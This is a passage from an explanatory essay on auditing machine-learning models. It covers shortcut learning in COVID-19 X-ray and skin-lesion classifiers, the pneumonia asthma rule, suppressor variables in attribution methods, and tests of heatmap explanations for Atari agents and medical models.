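A drop like this could have other causes. "Positive" may mean different things in the two datasets, because scientific papers tend to print X-rays with visible disease, while the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests. Some of the Valencia patients may have had normal-looking lungs, which even a sound classifier would miss. The researchers therefore relabelled the Valencia images, counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. The score of a classifier trained with the new labels still fell from 0.97 to 0.74.

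They also tried simpler models, in case the large networks were unusually prone to learning quirks of the data, but the gap did not shrink. These checks made a shortcut the most likely explanation but did not show what the shortcut was.

### Heatmaps and generated images

The heatmaps came from Expected Gradients, a gradient method that still works where the score has levelled off. Suppose a score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as a pixel brightens from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 0.9 up to full brightness. Expected Gradients blends a reference image into the actual one and averages the slopes along the way. For reference images *x*′ and a blending fraction α drawn evenly between 0 and 1, pixel *i* gets

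φᵢ = average of (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ.

With a black reference image, the pixel in the example gets credit for the whole 0.8 rise in the score. DeGrave and colleagues used COVID-negative training images as references.

The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted arrows that journals had printed on their figures and laterality markers, the letters that label the patient's left or right side. They also highlighted image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, areas that radiologists don't routinely use to look for COVID-19. In the heatmap for one positive X-ray, the brightest areas were the bottom corners.

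For a second kind of explanation, the researchers trained a CycleGAN, which translates images between two collections. One network makes COVID-negative X-rays look positive, and another does the reverse. Two more networks are trained to classify images as translated or real, which pushes the translators to change whatever distinguishes the collections. Translating an image there and back must also restore the original, which discourages needless changes.

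The CycleGAN made the lungs more or less opaque, so the data did contain real signs of disease. It also changed the markers and the brightness of the image borders. These changes describe only the data, because the CycleGAN did not use the COVID-19 classifiers. To test whether the classifiers relied on the altered features, the researchers gave them the translated images. Their AUC against the original labels fell from above 0.99 to between 0.11 and 0.14. The classifiers therefore relied mostly on features that the CycleGAN had altered, but those included the lungs as well as the markers.

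### Swapping markers and moving shoulders

To test whether the markers affected the prediction, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. They measured the output in log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability of COVID-19. The output for the negative X-ray rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one chance in a million to about an even chance.

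The positive X-ray's score fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which still corresponds to a probability of almost 99%. Its marker influenced the score, but other parts of the image were enough for a confident diagnosis.

Pasting anything into an X-ray might change a classifier's scores, so as a control the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive score as much as the marker did, and only about four raised the negative score as much.

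They also tested the effect of shoulder position, which tended to be higher in the positive images. Copying the shoulders of a negative X-ray into its top corners raised the classifier's log odds of COVID-19 by about 6.5. This multiplied the predicted odds several hundred times, but the predicted probability stayed below 1%. The heatmap highlighted the shoulders only after they had been copied there.

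Two or three striking images could be exceptions, so the researchers repeated each experiment on 20 randomly chosen X-rays. The targeted edit had a larger effect than the average random patch in every X-ray.

### Ruling out the heatmaps and the expectation

These edits would be evidence against the classifier even if the heatmaps were worthless. The researchers also tested the heatmaps. In 100 X-rays that the classifier had labelled negative, they took the 10% of pixels with the largest attributions and replaced them with pixels from an average positive image. This raised the COVID-19 score more than replacing random pixels did. The test is fairly easy to pass, but passing it makes it unlikely that the heatmaps are completely misleading.

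The expectation could have been wrong if the unexpected features were real evidence of COVID-19. The style of a marker isn't evidence of the disease, because it depends on where the X-ray was taken. The direction of the X-ray beam isn't reliable evidence either. In the Valencia dataset, the beam passed from front to back in 58% of positive images and 5% of negative ones. In the mixed dataset, it did so in 26% of the images from papers and websites and 40% of the hospital's negative images. A classifier that learned the Valencia pattern would be misled by the mixed images.

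Patient sex is less clear-cut, because men were more often positive in both datasets. Networks of the same design could predict sex and beam direction from outside images with AUCs of about 0.95 or higher. The COVID-19 classifiers could therefore have used sex as a clue, although this doesn't prove that they did. A doctor already knows the patient's sex, so a score based on it adds little. Because such a clue can also work at other hospitals, a good result on outside images can't rule out shortcuts.

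### Changing the training data

The researchers cropped the images to their central 75% to remove the markers and retrained the classifiers, but scores at other hospitals did not improve. This is probably because the images contain many redundant shortcuts, and a classifier trained without one will learn another. The result alone could also suggest that the markers were harmless, but the swaps contradict that.

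The researchers then built a matched dataset by keeping the positive X-rays from the Valencia dataset and replacing the negative ones with X-rays from the same hospitals and period. The new dataset was only about a twentieth of the size, but the same kind of network trained on it reached an AUC of 0.80 on the mixed images, up from 0.70. Its AUC on images from its training sources was 0.79, so the gap had disappeared.

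This is the strongest evidence that the training data caused the fault, because the network's design had not changed. The researchers also compared heatmaps for 21 positive X-rays and judged that 19 had shifted towards the lungs. The other two highlighted a gas bubble in the stomach and a medical device, so better data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the original classifiers' performance. This is plausible because the classifiers lost about half of their performance at other hospitals, and shortcuts may explain some of the rest. But no experiment measured the share directly.

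### What the heatmaps alone would have left open

Several of the original developers had checked their models with heatmaps. They typically published one to three images and reported no shortcuts. Even a larger set of heatmaps would not have shown how much a marker changed the score, or whether a highlight on the lungs meant the model was detecting disease. Sex and beam direction affect the whole image, so they would be hard to spot on any heatmap.

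*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports heatmaps that highlighted diseased areas of the lungs, but also heart-monitor wires, tubes and annotations. The audit included no interventions, so it could identify the wires, tubes and annotations only as possible shortcuts.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) report in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that heatmaps are also poor at flagging individual mistakes. They divided the share of attribution inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers, so a chest that covers half the image and gets 80% of the attribution scores 1.6. The shapes and vehicles experiments lacked this kind of baseline. For DenseNet-121, the median score was around 1.6 for both correct and incorrect diagnoses.

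This measure had an AUC of 0.48 at the training hospital, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi for distinguishing true positive diagnoses from false ones. The model's own confidence did better at all three, with AUCs of 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69. A heatmap centred on the chest is therefore little reassurance that a particular patient's positive diagnosis is correct. The study doesn't rule out using heatmaps to find shortcuts across a whole dataset, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

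### Skin-lesion classifiers

Heatmaps suit skin lesions even less, because features such as colour and texture overlap or spread across the whole picture. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used generated images to audit five classifiers, including two smartphone apps. For each classifier, they trained a network to produce a "benign" and a "malignant" version of the same photograph. Unlike the CycleGAN, this network learned from the classifier's own outputs, and training rewarded only changes that moved those outputs in the intended direction.

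Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of these images without knowing which version was which. They recorded every difference they could describe, and the researchers compared the list with medical knowledge.

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Medical relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards "malignant", with one exception | Dermatologists use it too |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Varied by classifier | May indicate sun damage, a risk factor for melanoma |
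| Hair | Varied, partly by type of photograph | At most a clue to where on the body the lesion is |
| Pink tint | Varied by classifier | Probably lighting or camera settings |

The established guidelines for diagnosing melanoma don't include the brown spots, but DeGrave cites later research that found sun-damaged skin around melanomas more often than around harmless moles. An auditor who expected a classifier to use only the lesion would have had to reconsider. This finding doesn't justify classifiers that treated the spots as a sign of a benign lesion.

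The researchers confirmed the effect of the pink tint by changing the colour of 20,260 photographs. Making the images pinker shifted the predictions of one classifier, DeepDerm, towards "benign" and those of the Scanoma app towards "malignant", as the researchers had predicted from the generated images. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), DeGrave describes such effects as spurious associations that should not influence a clinical decision.

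Some cases remained unresolved. The "malignant" versions often had darker surrounding skin, which could reflect skin tone or poor lighting. The results of further brightness experiments depended on the method. The dermatologists could also report only differences they were able to notice and name.

### Shortcuts in newer models

Recent chest X-ray models are trained on much larger collections and detect many conditions at once, but they also rely on shortcuts. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used a generative model to add one disease at a time to real X-rays that showed none. Two radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For the six conditions used in the main tests, the requested disease was present in 89% to 99% of cases.

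Adding one disease changed the predictions for the others in every model tested. Ark+, a large general-purpose model, relied least on such shortcuts, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for all the other conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points.

Flaws in the test may explain part of this, because the edits often added conditions that Cooke and colleagues had not asked for. For most other conditions, 35% to 50% of the images meant to show them also showed an enlarged heart. For fluid in the lungs, the figure was 92%. A higher score for an enlarged heart would be correct in those images. A higher score for a hernia after a lung mass was added is harder to explain this way.

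Training a model on both real and edited X-rays greatly reduced the problem and improved its AUC for most conditions, including at outside hospitals. However, the retrained model tended to underestimate other diseases when one was present. Each edit was designed to add only one disease, so the new training data introduced a new shortcut.

Evidence about medical devices is more tentative. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a drain in an X-ray can reveal a diagnosis that someone has already made. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied a model trained on X-rays and medical text. They trained simple classifiers on its internal layers and found signs that the model uses drains, including an AUC of 0.840 for images with a drain and 0.812 for those without. But when they inspected five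 images automatically labelled "no drain", three contained one.

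## A pneumonia model and a noise-cancelling variable: mismatches caused by a mistaken expectation

The COVID-19 classifiers violated a sensible expectation about what an X-ray model should use. A model that describes its data correctly can also surprise experts if they were wrong about what such a model would contain. The best-known example is a pneumonia model.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and safer for them because hospitals carry their own dangers. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each feature a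 weight and adds up the results.

The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients.

The researchers asked the project's doctors about the pattern. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract that retells the story, the doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

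The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they decided against using the networks on real patients because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then recommend sending them home. The project chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it.

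### A model made of readable terms

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a more accurate model that people could still read. It is a generalised additive model with a few pairwise terms:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the predicted probability of death and β₀ is a baseline. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each *f*ᵢⱼ covers a pair of features, such as age and cancer. To score a patient, the model takes one value from each curve and adds them.

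The dataset had 46 features for 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. The model had one curve for each feature and 10 terms for pairs of features, so a doctor could look through all 56 terms. On patients held back for testing, it had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and a random forest (0.846).

The model's explanation also needs no separate check of faithfulness, at least in the narrow sense, because the asthma term is a number that the model adds to the score. That term was again negative. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) modelled the same data in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* and found that a history of asthma reduced the odds of death by 20%, which would lower a risk of 11% to 9%.

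Other terms looked odd for more ordinary reasons. The curve for heart rate was flat from 40 to 120 because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database had apparently stored every normal heart rate as zero. The model also predicted a drop in risk above age 100, which Caruana and colleagues attributed to overfitting, because so few patients were that old.

### Risk under which care?

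The doctors expected asthma to make pneumonia more dangerous. That is a claim about patients who receive the same care. The model estimates something else, the risk of death given the care that patients with asthma usually get:

P(death | asthma) = Σ P(care | asthma) × P(death | asthma, care),

where the sum runs over the kinds of care.

Suppose that on an ordinary ward, 18% of pneumonia patients with asthma die, compared with 12% of those without it. Intensive care cuts both rates by two-thirds, to 6% and 4%. Doctors send 90% of the asthma patients to intensive care but only 10% of the others. The overall death rate is then 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 18% = 7.2% for asthma patients and 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 12% = 11.2% for the others. Asthma raises the risk of death by half at each level of care, but a smaller share of asthma patients die because most of them receive intensive care. To predict deaths accurately,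 a model with no information about care must treat asthma as protective.

So the expectation was correct about the disease but mistaken about the model, and anyone who believed that an accurate model of these data would give asthma a positive term had to revise that belief. A model used to decide whom to admit *should* still treat asthma as a danger, because that decision depends on what would happen to the patient at home.

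Lengerich and colleagues describe the patients as inpatients at 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988, so the data don't show how asthma patients would have fared at home. If a hospital had used the predictions to send them home, it would have taken away the treatment that made their predicted risk low. I would therefore call the model both accurate and unsafe. This problem is harder to detect than a shortcut in an X-ray model. The model would probably stay accurate at any other hospital that rushes asthma patients to intensive care, so a test on outside data would not reveal the danger.

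The doctors' explanation is plausible, but it rests on their account of their own practice, not on a comparison of patients who received different care. It also matters which of their two reasons is the main one. If intensive care saved these patients, their risk at home would be high, but if they came in earlier, with milder pneumonia, part of the lower risk would remain wherever doctors treated them. Finding out would require withholding the usual care from some asthma patients, which Caruana rules out as unethical.

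Repairing the model is comparatively easy, because an expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. Every term averages zero over the training data, so deleting one doesn't shift the average prediction. Dropping the asthma column and retraining is riskier, because the model could learn the same pattern from a correlated feature such as wheezing.

Caruana and colleagues found two more terms of this kind: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. In the later analysis, a history of chest pain reduced the odds of death by more than 30% and chronic lung disease by 18%. The researchers again suspected that early and aggressive treatment was the reason, but proposed to edit the terms only if further investigation confirmed it.

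### Jumps at round numbers

Lengerich and colleagues used the lesson of the asthma rule to develop a method of searching for treatment effects. Without treatment, risk should change smoothly as a blood test result gets worse. If an additive model's risk curve suddenly jumps, or turns downwards where patients are sickest, doctors may be starting a treatment at that test value.

Suppose the untreated risk of death equals the test result in per cent, so a result of 9 means a 9% risk, and treatment brings anyone's risk to 6%. Doctors should treat patients with results above 6. If they wait until 10 because it is easy to remember, the observed risk climbs with the test result to almost 10%, then drops to 6%. A patient with a result of 9 goes untreated, and their risk is 3 percentage points higher than it would be with treatment. If doctors follow the rule only loosely, the curve has a hump instead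 of a sharp drop.

To find jumps, the software replaces a piece of the curve with a straight line and checks how much worse the model fits the data. To find humps, it looks for places where the curve stops rising and starts falling. It ignores dips, because they usually mark the healthy range of a test.

In the pneumonia data, risk rose quickly as blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, went from 30 to 40 mg/dL, and then levelled off. Risk also jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80. Patients with creatinine above 5 mg/dL, a sign of advanced kidney failure, were more likely to survive than the model's other terms would predict.

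The researchers then compared three versions of MIMIC, a database covering three decades of intensive care at a single hospital system. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 had smoothed out over time, but the one at 80 remained. The risk curve for sodium had a hump in all three versions. Risk started to fall at 150 mEq/L, and patients above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145, whose sodium was much closer to normal.

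The newest version also records treatments, which allowed a check that the asthma case lacked. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes at the sodium level where risk began to fall. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6 mg/dL, and risk was highest between 3 and 5. These records don't come from the mortality model, so they are separate evidence that treatment shaped the curves.

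The jumps are weaker evidence that earlier treatment would save lives, a possibility Lengerich and colleagues raise. Patients above and below a threshold can differ in other ways. For instance, someone on long-term dialysis may have had high creatinine for years without being acutely ill. The researchers acknowledge that some jumps may reflect sparse data and that only prospective studies could establish cause and effect.

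### A variable that cancels noise

Asthma was at least correlated with survival. A model can also need a variable that has no correlation with the answer at all.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example from brain recording. One sensor picks up the brain signal that researchers want, mixed with a strong disturbance such as the heartbeat. Another sensor picks up only the heartbeat. With *y* for the signal and *d* for the disturbance,

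*x*₁ = *y* + *d*

*x*₂ = *d*

and therefore *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂.

The best model subtracts the second sensor from the first, so it gives them weights of +1 and −1. But if the heartbeat is independent of the brain signal, *x*₂ alone contains no information about *y*. Statisticians call this kind of variable a suppressor, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another variable.

The loss from leaving it out can be large. Let *y* have a variance of 1 and *d* a variance of 4. The best linear prediction from *x*₁ alone is *b* × *x*₁, where

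*b* = cov(*x*₁, *y*) / var(*x*₁) = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2,

and the share of the variance of *y* that it explains is

cov(*x*₁, *y*)² / ( var(*x*₁) × var(*y*) ) = 1 / 5 = 20%.

The model explains 100% with both sensors and nothing with *x*₂ alone, so the Shapley value assigns *x*₂ 40 of the 100 percentage points.

An auditor who knows that *x*₂ is unrelated to *y* might well expect its weight to be zero. On finding −1, the auditor would report a shortcut or a bug in a perfect model. The auditor's mistake would be to assume that a model uses a variable only for the information that variable contains on its own.

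A suppressor can even have the largest weight in the model. In another example from the same paper, only the first of two channels differs between the two classes, and its correlation with the class is 0.83. The best linear classifier raises the correlation to 0.92 by giving the second channel twice as much weight as the first. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

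Suppressors also occur outside sensor data. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) imagine a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to determine whether a reading is high for that patient.

An auditor concerned about age discrimination might ask the developers to remove age from such a model, but this could have the opposite of the intended effect. With both variables, the prediction equals *y* and doesn't vary with *d*. Without *x*₂, it becomes 0.2 × (*y* + *d*), and 80% of its variance comes from *d*. If *d* is the effect of age on blood pressure, removing age from the inputs makes the output depend on age.

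A suppressor still deserves some scrutiny, because the subtraction works only while the relation between the variables stays the same. If a new machine recorded the heartbeat at double strength, the model would compute *y* + *d* − 2*d* = *y* − *d*. Its average squared error would be 4, compared with 1 for always predicting the average of *y*.

### Does a score for a suppressor count as an error?

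Haufe and colleagues think attribution methods fail as quality control because they highlight suppressors. They propose the statistical association property, which allows a method to mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the answer. The idea goes back to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), which defined importance in terms of the data, not the model.

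Most popular methods don't meet this requirement, including gradients, LIME, SHAP and several others listed in the 2026 paper. An auditor therefore can't tell from a high score whether the model exploits a feature as a shortcut or subtracts it as noise. Testing faithfulness by deleting features doesn't help, because deleting a suppressor also makes the predictions worse. Additive models have the same problem, so even a readable curve may belong to a suppressor. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) concludes that interpreting an explanation requires knowing how the data are distributed.

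The obvious reply is that the model does use *x*₂, so an explanation of it should reflect that. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) provide a basis for this reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, where they argue that Shapley values can describe either the model or the data, depending on how the method fills in missing features, and that the right choice depends on the purpose.

A recording with *y* = 1 and *d* = 3 has *x*₁ = 4 and *x*₂ = 3. If both sensors average zero and the method fills in a missing sensor with values from any recording, *x*₁ gets +4 and *x*₂ gets −3, values that follow the model's arithmetic exactly.

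The method can instead fill in the missing sensor using only values that fit the known sensor's reading. If *y* and *d* follow bell curves, the expected output is 0.8 given only *x*₁ = 4, and 0 given only *x*₂ = 3. Adding *x*₁ first gives 0.8 to *x*₁ and leaves 0.2 for *x*₂. Adding *x*₂ first gives 0 to *x*₂ and leaves 1 for *x*₁. The average scores are 0.9 for *x*₁ and 0.1 for *x*₂. This version reflects the data much better, but it doesn't meet Haufe's requirement either, because the suppressor still gets a score above zero.

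Chen and colleagues tried both versions on practical tasks. For a model of loan defaults, they replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from the version that follows the model, so that version is better for showing rejected applicants what would lower their predicted risk. The other version was better at finding which 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response, because it shares credit among correlated genes. Chen and colleagues consider following the model the best choice for most applications of explainable AI.

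Much of the dispute comes from the word "use". The model uses *x*₂ in the sense that editing the file to raise *x*₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1. But if the patient's heartbeat itself gets stronger by 1, both sensors rise and the output doesn't change. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, but they object to what people infer from the result.

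They are right on that narrower point, but their requirement is a poor definition of importance for a model. Suppose the answer is "yes" when two fair coins land on the same side and "no" otherwise. Neither coin alone is associated with the answer, so a method that met the requirement would have to give both a score of zero, even though the two coins together determine the answer.

An auditor can keep the score and check the inference separately. To find out whether *x*₂ is a suppressor, the auditor can measure its association with *y* in the data, alone and in combination with other features, without using an explanation method.

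Some methods also do the conversion automatically. For a linear model, one can replace each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, which in the sensor example is 1 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the approach to other models by first fitting a simple linear model around one input. On the XAI-TRIS benchmark, this method wrongly highlighted fewer features than its competitors. A zero for *x*₂ would mislead an engineer who wants to know what happens if the second sensor breaks, so the converted scores supplement the ordinary ones rather than replace them.

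### Watermarks that carry no information

The reply that attributions correctly show what the model uses is much less convincing for heatmaps. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three sets of photographs. In one set, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark. In another, half the photographs of each animal had one, so the watermark was uninformative but could act as a suppressor where it covered the animal. The last set had no watermarks.

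The networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it was no longer correlated with dogs. If heatmaps reflected what a network had learned, they should have highlighted the watermark most strongly for these networks.

All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark area for every network, including those trained on images without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the area received, compared with at most 3% for whether the watermark had been informative in training. The heatmaps looked similar to the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

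The networks trained without watermarks responded to them slightly. Their AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the images had one, so some attribution to the watermark was justified. But an auditor could not have used these heatmaps to tell the faulty networks from the sound ones, and would have to question the explanation method before revising any expectation about the model. One of the five methods used the same settings that had revealed the watermark in the horse pictures. The horse classifier may still have relied on its watermark, but the heatmap alone is weaker evidence of this than it once seemed.

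### An unexpected signal for Alzheimer's disease

Sometimes the surprising feature is worth studying for its own sake. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published by the AI company Goodfire in January 2026, describes such a case in Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that the company Prima Mente had trained on human DNA. With a classifier added on top, Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood.

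The researchers expected the model to rely on methylation, chemical marks on DNA that earlier studies had linked to the disease. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity and found that it contained information about both methylation and the length of the DNA fragments. To see which mattered for the diagnosis, they split the activity into simpler components and computed attributions for each. Nine components accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

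The fragment-length signal might have been a quirk of one group of blood samples. To test this, the researchers built a small logistic regression model that used only fragment lengths. They chose 11 of 2,478 features using data from the 81 people in the original study, then tested the model on 25 people from a different study. This test doesn't depend on whether the explanation of Pleiades was faithful, because the small model doesn't use Pleiades to make its predictions.

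| Features in the simple model | AUC on the 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The interval for fragment length lies above 0.5, so the signal probably isn't due to chance. But this interval overlaps widely with the one for methylation, and 25 people are too few to establish that fragment length is the better predictor.

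The researchers also tested their final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where its AUC was 0.51. Goodfire says this suggests the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. But a classifier that performed poorly on any new dataset would get the same score. The result would be stronger evidence of specificity if the Parkinson's dataset had also included some Alzheimer's patients and the classifier had identified them.

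The new group differed from the original in age and in how doctors diagnosed the disease, which made the test harder to pass. But fragment length could still track some difference between patients and healthy people unrelated to the disease, and Goodfire acknowledges that only laboratory work can establish a biological mechanism. Tests on larger groups were under way when the results came out.

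## Atari agents and a cancer risk model: testing the story told about a heatmap

The researchers who studied the Alzheimer's model could name the feature it relied on, fragment length, and then test that claim on new patients. With a heatmap, someone first has to look at the colours and write down what the model is doing, and that description can be wrong even when the heatmap is accurate.

In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues treat the heatmap as a measurement and use "explanation" only for what someone writes about it. They compare heatmaps to early pictures of mitochondria. A nineteenth-century microscopist could see something like a striped jellybean inside a cell, but could not tell from the image that the structure produced the cell's energy.

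They define an explanation as a hypothesis, in ordinary language, about what a model does. It must predict the model's output for the kinds of input it is meant to cover. Suppose a classifier learned to tell cows from camels using photographs of cows in meadows and camels in deserts. "It sorts meadows from deserts" is an explanation because it predicts that the classifier will call a cow on sand a camel.

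A good explanation also has to meet three criteria. It should be open to criticism, so that an experiment could count against it. It should be hard to vary, so that changing a detail, such as replacing "meadow" with "airplane", spoils its predictions. And it should not depend on authority, so it makes no difference whether a famous pathologist or a student proposed it. In slides for a talk on *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris gives the example of a sun that rises when the sun gods wake, "because my mom told me so", where the gods could be swapped for dragons without changing the explanation's predictions.

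### What papers claimed about game-playing agents

Many published claims about heatmaps would fail the first criterion. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed research on agents that play Atari video games. These agents are neural networks that take the screen image as input, choose moves, and learn by trial and error from rewards such as points. Researchers often draw heatmaps over the screen to work out what an agent is doing.

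Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims based on heatmaps from 11 papers in a set of 90. Every claim identified the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also included an explanation of its behaviour. Only three were supported by any further experiment.

Some of the explanations attribute human thoughts or feelings to the agent. Near the end of a stage in a racing game, the highlights moved from the other cars to a counter, and one paper wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance". Another reported that an agent in a submarine game had misunderstood a diver as an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues object that nobody could falsify a "misunderstanding". That is a little harsh, since one could reword the claim to predict that the agent fires at divers as often as at enemies, though the paper did not do so.

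One of the three tested claims, based on heatmaps, was that the Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions. The researchers put an extra pellet beside a route the agent had followed in training. An agent that had learned to look for pellets should have collected it, but this one left it and kept to its usual route.

To make such tests routine, Atrey and colleagues propose a template:

> {Objects} are highlighted, so the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}.

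They then change the game and check whether the heatmap changes as the completed sentence implies. Most heatmap methods alter pixels, for example by blurring a region, which produces screens the game could never show. Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a set of rebuilt Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of each object, so the altered screen is still a proper game screen.

### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

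In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents often open a narrow tunnel through the wall that lets the ball reach the top layers, and heatmaps highlight the area around the tunnel. The popular story is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

If the agent aims at tunnels, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the whole wall shifts sideways. But the highlight on the tunnel became fainter when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks to the left and brighter when they moved them to the right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. They conclude that the highlight depends heavily on location and that the aiming explanation does not hold for all tunnels.

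The experiment supports the conclusion about location much better than the one about aiming. According to the hypothesis, the agent sends the ball towards the tunnel, but the researchers measured only how bright the tunnel was in the heatmap. The agent might aim equally well at both tunnels while the heatmap highlights just one, in which case the error would be in the heatmap. Researchers could test this fairly easily in Toybox by starting many games with the wall shifted and recording where the agent sends the ball.

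### The score and the enemies in Amidar

Amidar is a maze game similar to Pac-Man. In its heatmaps, the score display was often as bright as the agent's figure, which is odd because the score only reflects past success. One possible explanation is that the agent uses the score to track its place in the game. The game runs the same way each time, so the agent could learn which turn to take next at a given score.

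Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. They then followed the agent for 1,000 steps and averaged over 50 samples.

The agent's rewards departed from the original run under every change, typically because it died early, and the paper reports that the resets and random numbers in particular made it play worse. The brightness of the score in the heatmaps hardly changed. Across three kinds of heatmap, the reported correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness ran from −0.10 to 0.29, so changes in brightness accounted for at most about 8% of the variation in changes in reward. Even that may be an overestimate, because the researchers froze an agent's reward and set the brightness to zero once it had died,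 so the agent's death alone could make both measures depart from the original run.

Scrambling the score hurt the agent's performance, so the heatmaps correctly highlighted it as important. But they highlighted the score display about equally whether its numbers were helpful or misleading, so they could not show what the agent used the score for.

Viewers also thought enemies got brighter on the heatmaps as they approached the agent. Atrey and colleagues first checked this on 1,000 frames of ordinary play, using heatmaps made by hiding one object at a time. They found no consistent relation between brightness and distance, and took this as an example of a false pattern that careful observation can expose without an experiment.

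In the appendix's heatmaps made by blurring part of the screen, the correlation between distance and brightness was negative for all five enemies, between −0.19 and −0.32. Nearer enemies were therefore slightly brighter. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. The viewers had seen a real pattern, at least with this method, but closeness probably did not cause it, which observation alone would not have shown.

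Atrey and colleagues recommend heatmaps for exploring what an agent might be doing, but not for explaining it. Their experiments cover two games and one type of agent, so they can't show how often explanations based on heatmaps are wrong. The survey is more worrying because it shows how rarely anyone had checked those explanations.

### A written explanation for a cancer risk model

Schirris and colleagues applied their definition to a medical model that other researchers had already tried to interpret. *End-to-end prognostication in colorectal cancer by deep learning* (Jiang, Hoffmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, which uses microscope slides of the tumour to predict survival after bowel cancer surgery. The software cuts each slide into square patches about a quarter of a millimetre wide. A neural network turns each patch into a list of numbers, gives the patch a weight and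 combines the results into one risk score for the patient.

The model performed well on 2,157 patients from outside the study it was trained on. In three separate groups, patients with high scores died of their cancer at roughly two to three times the rate of those with low scores.

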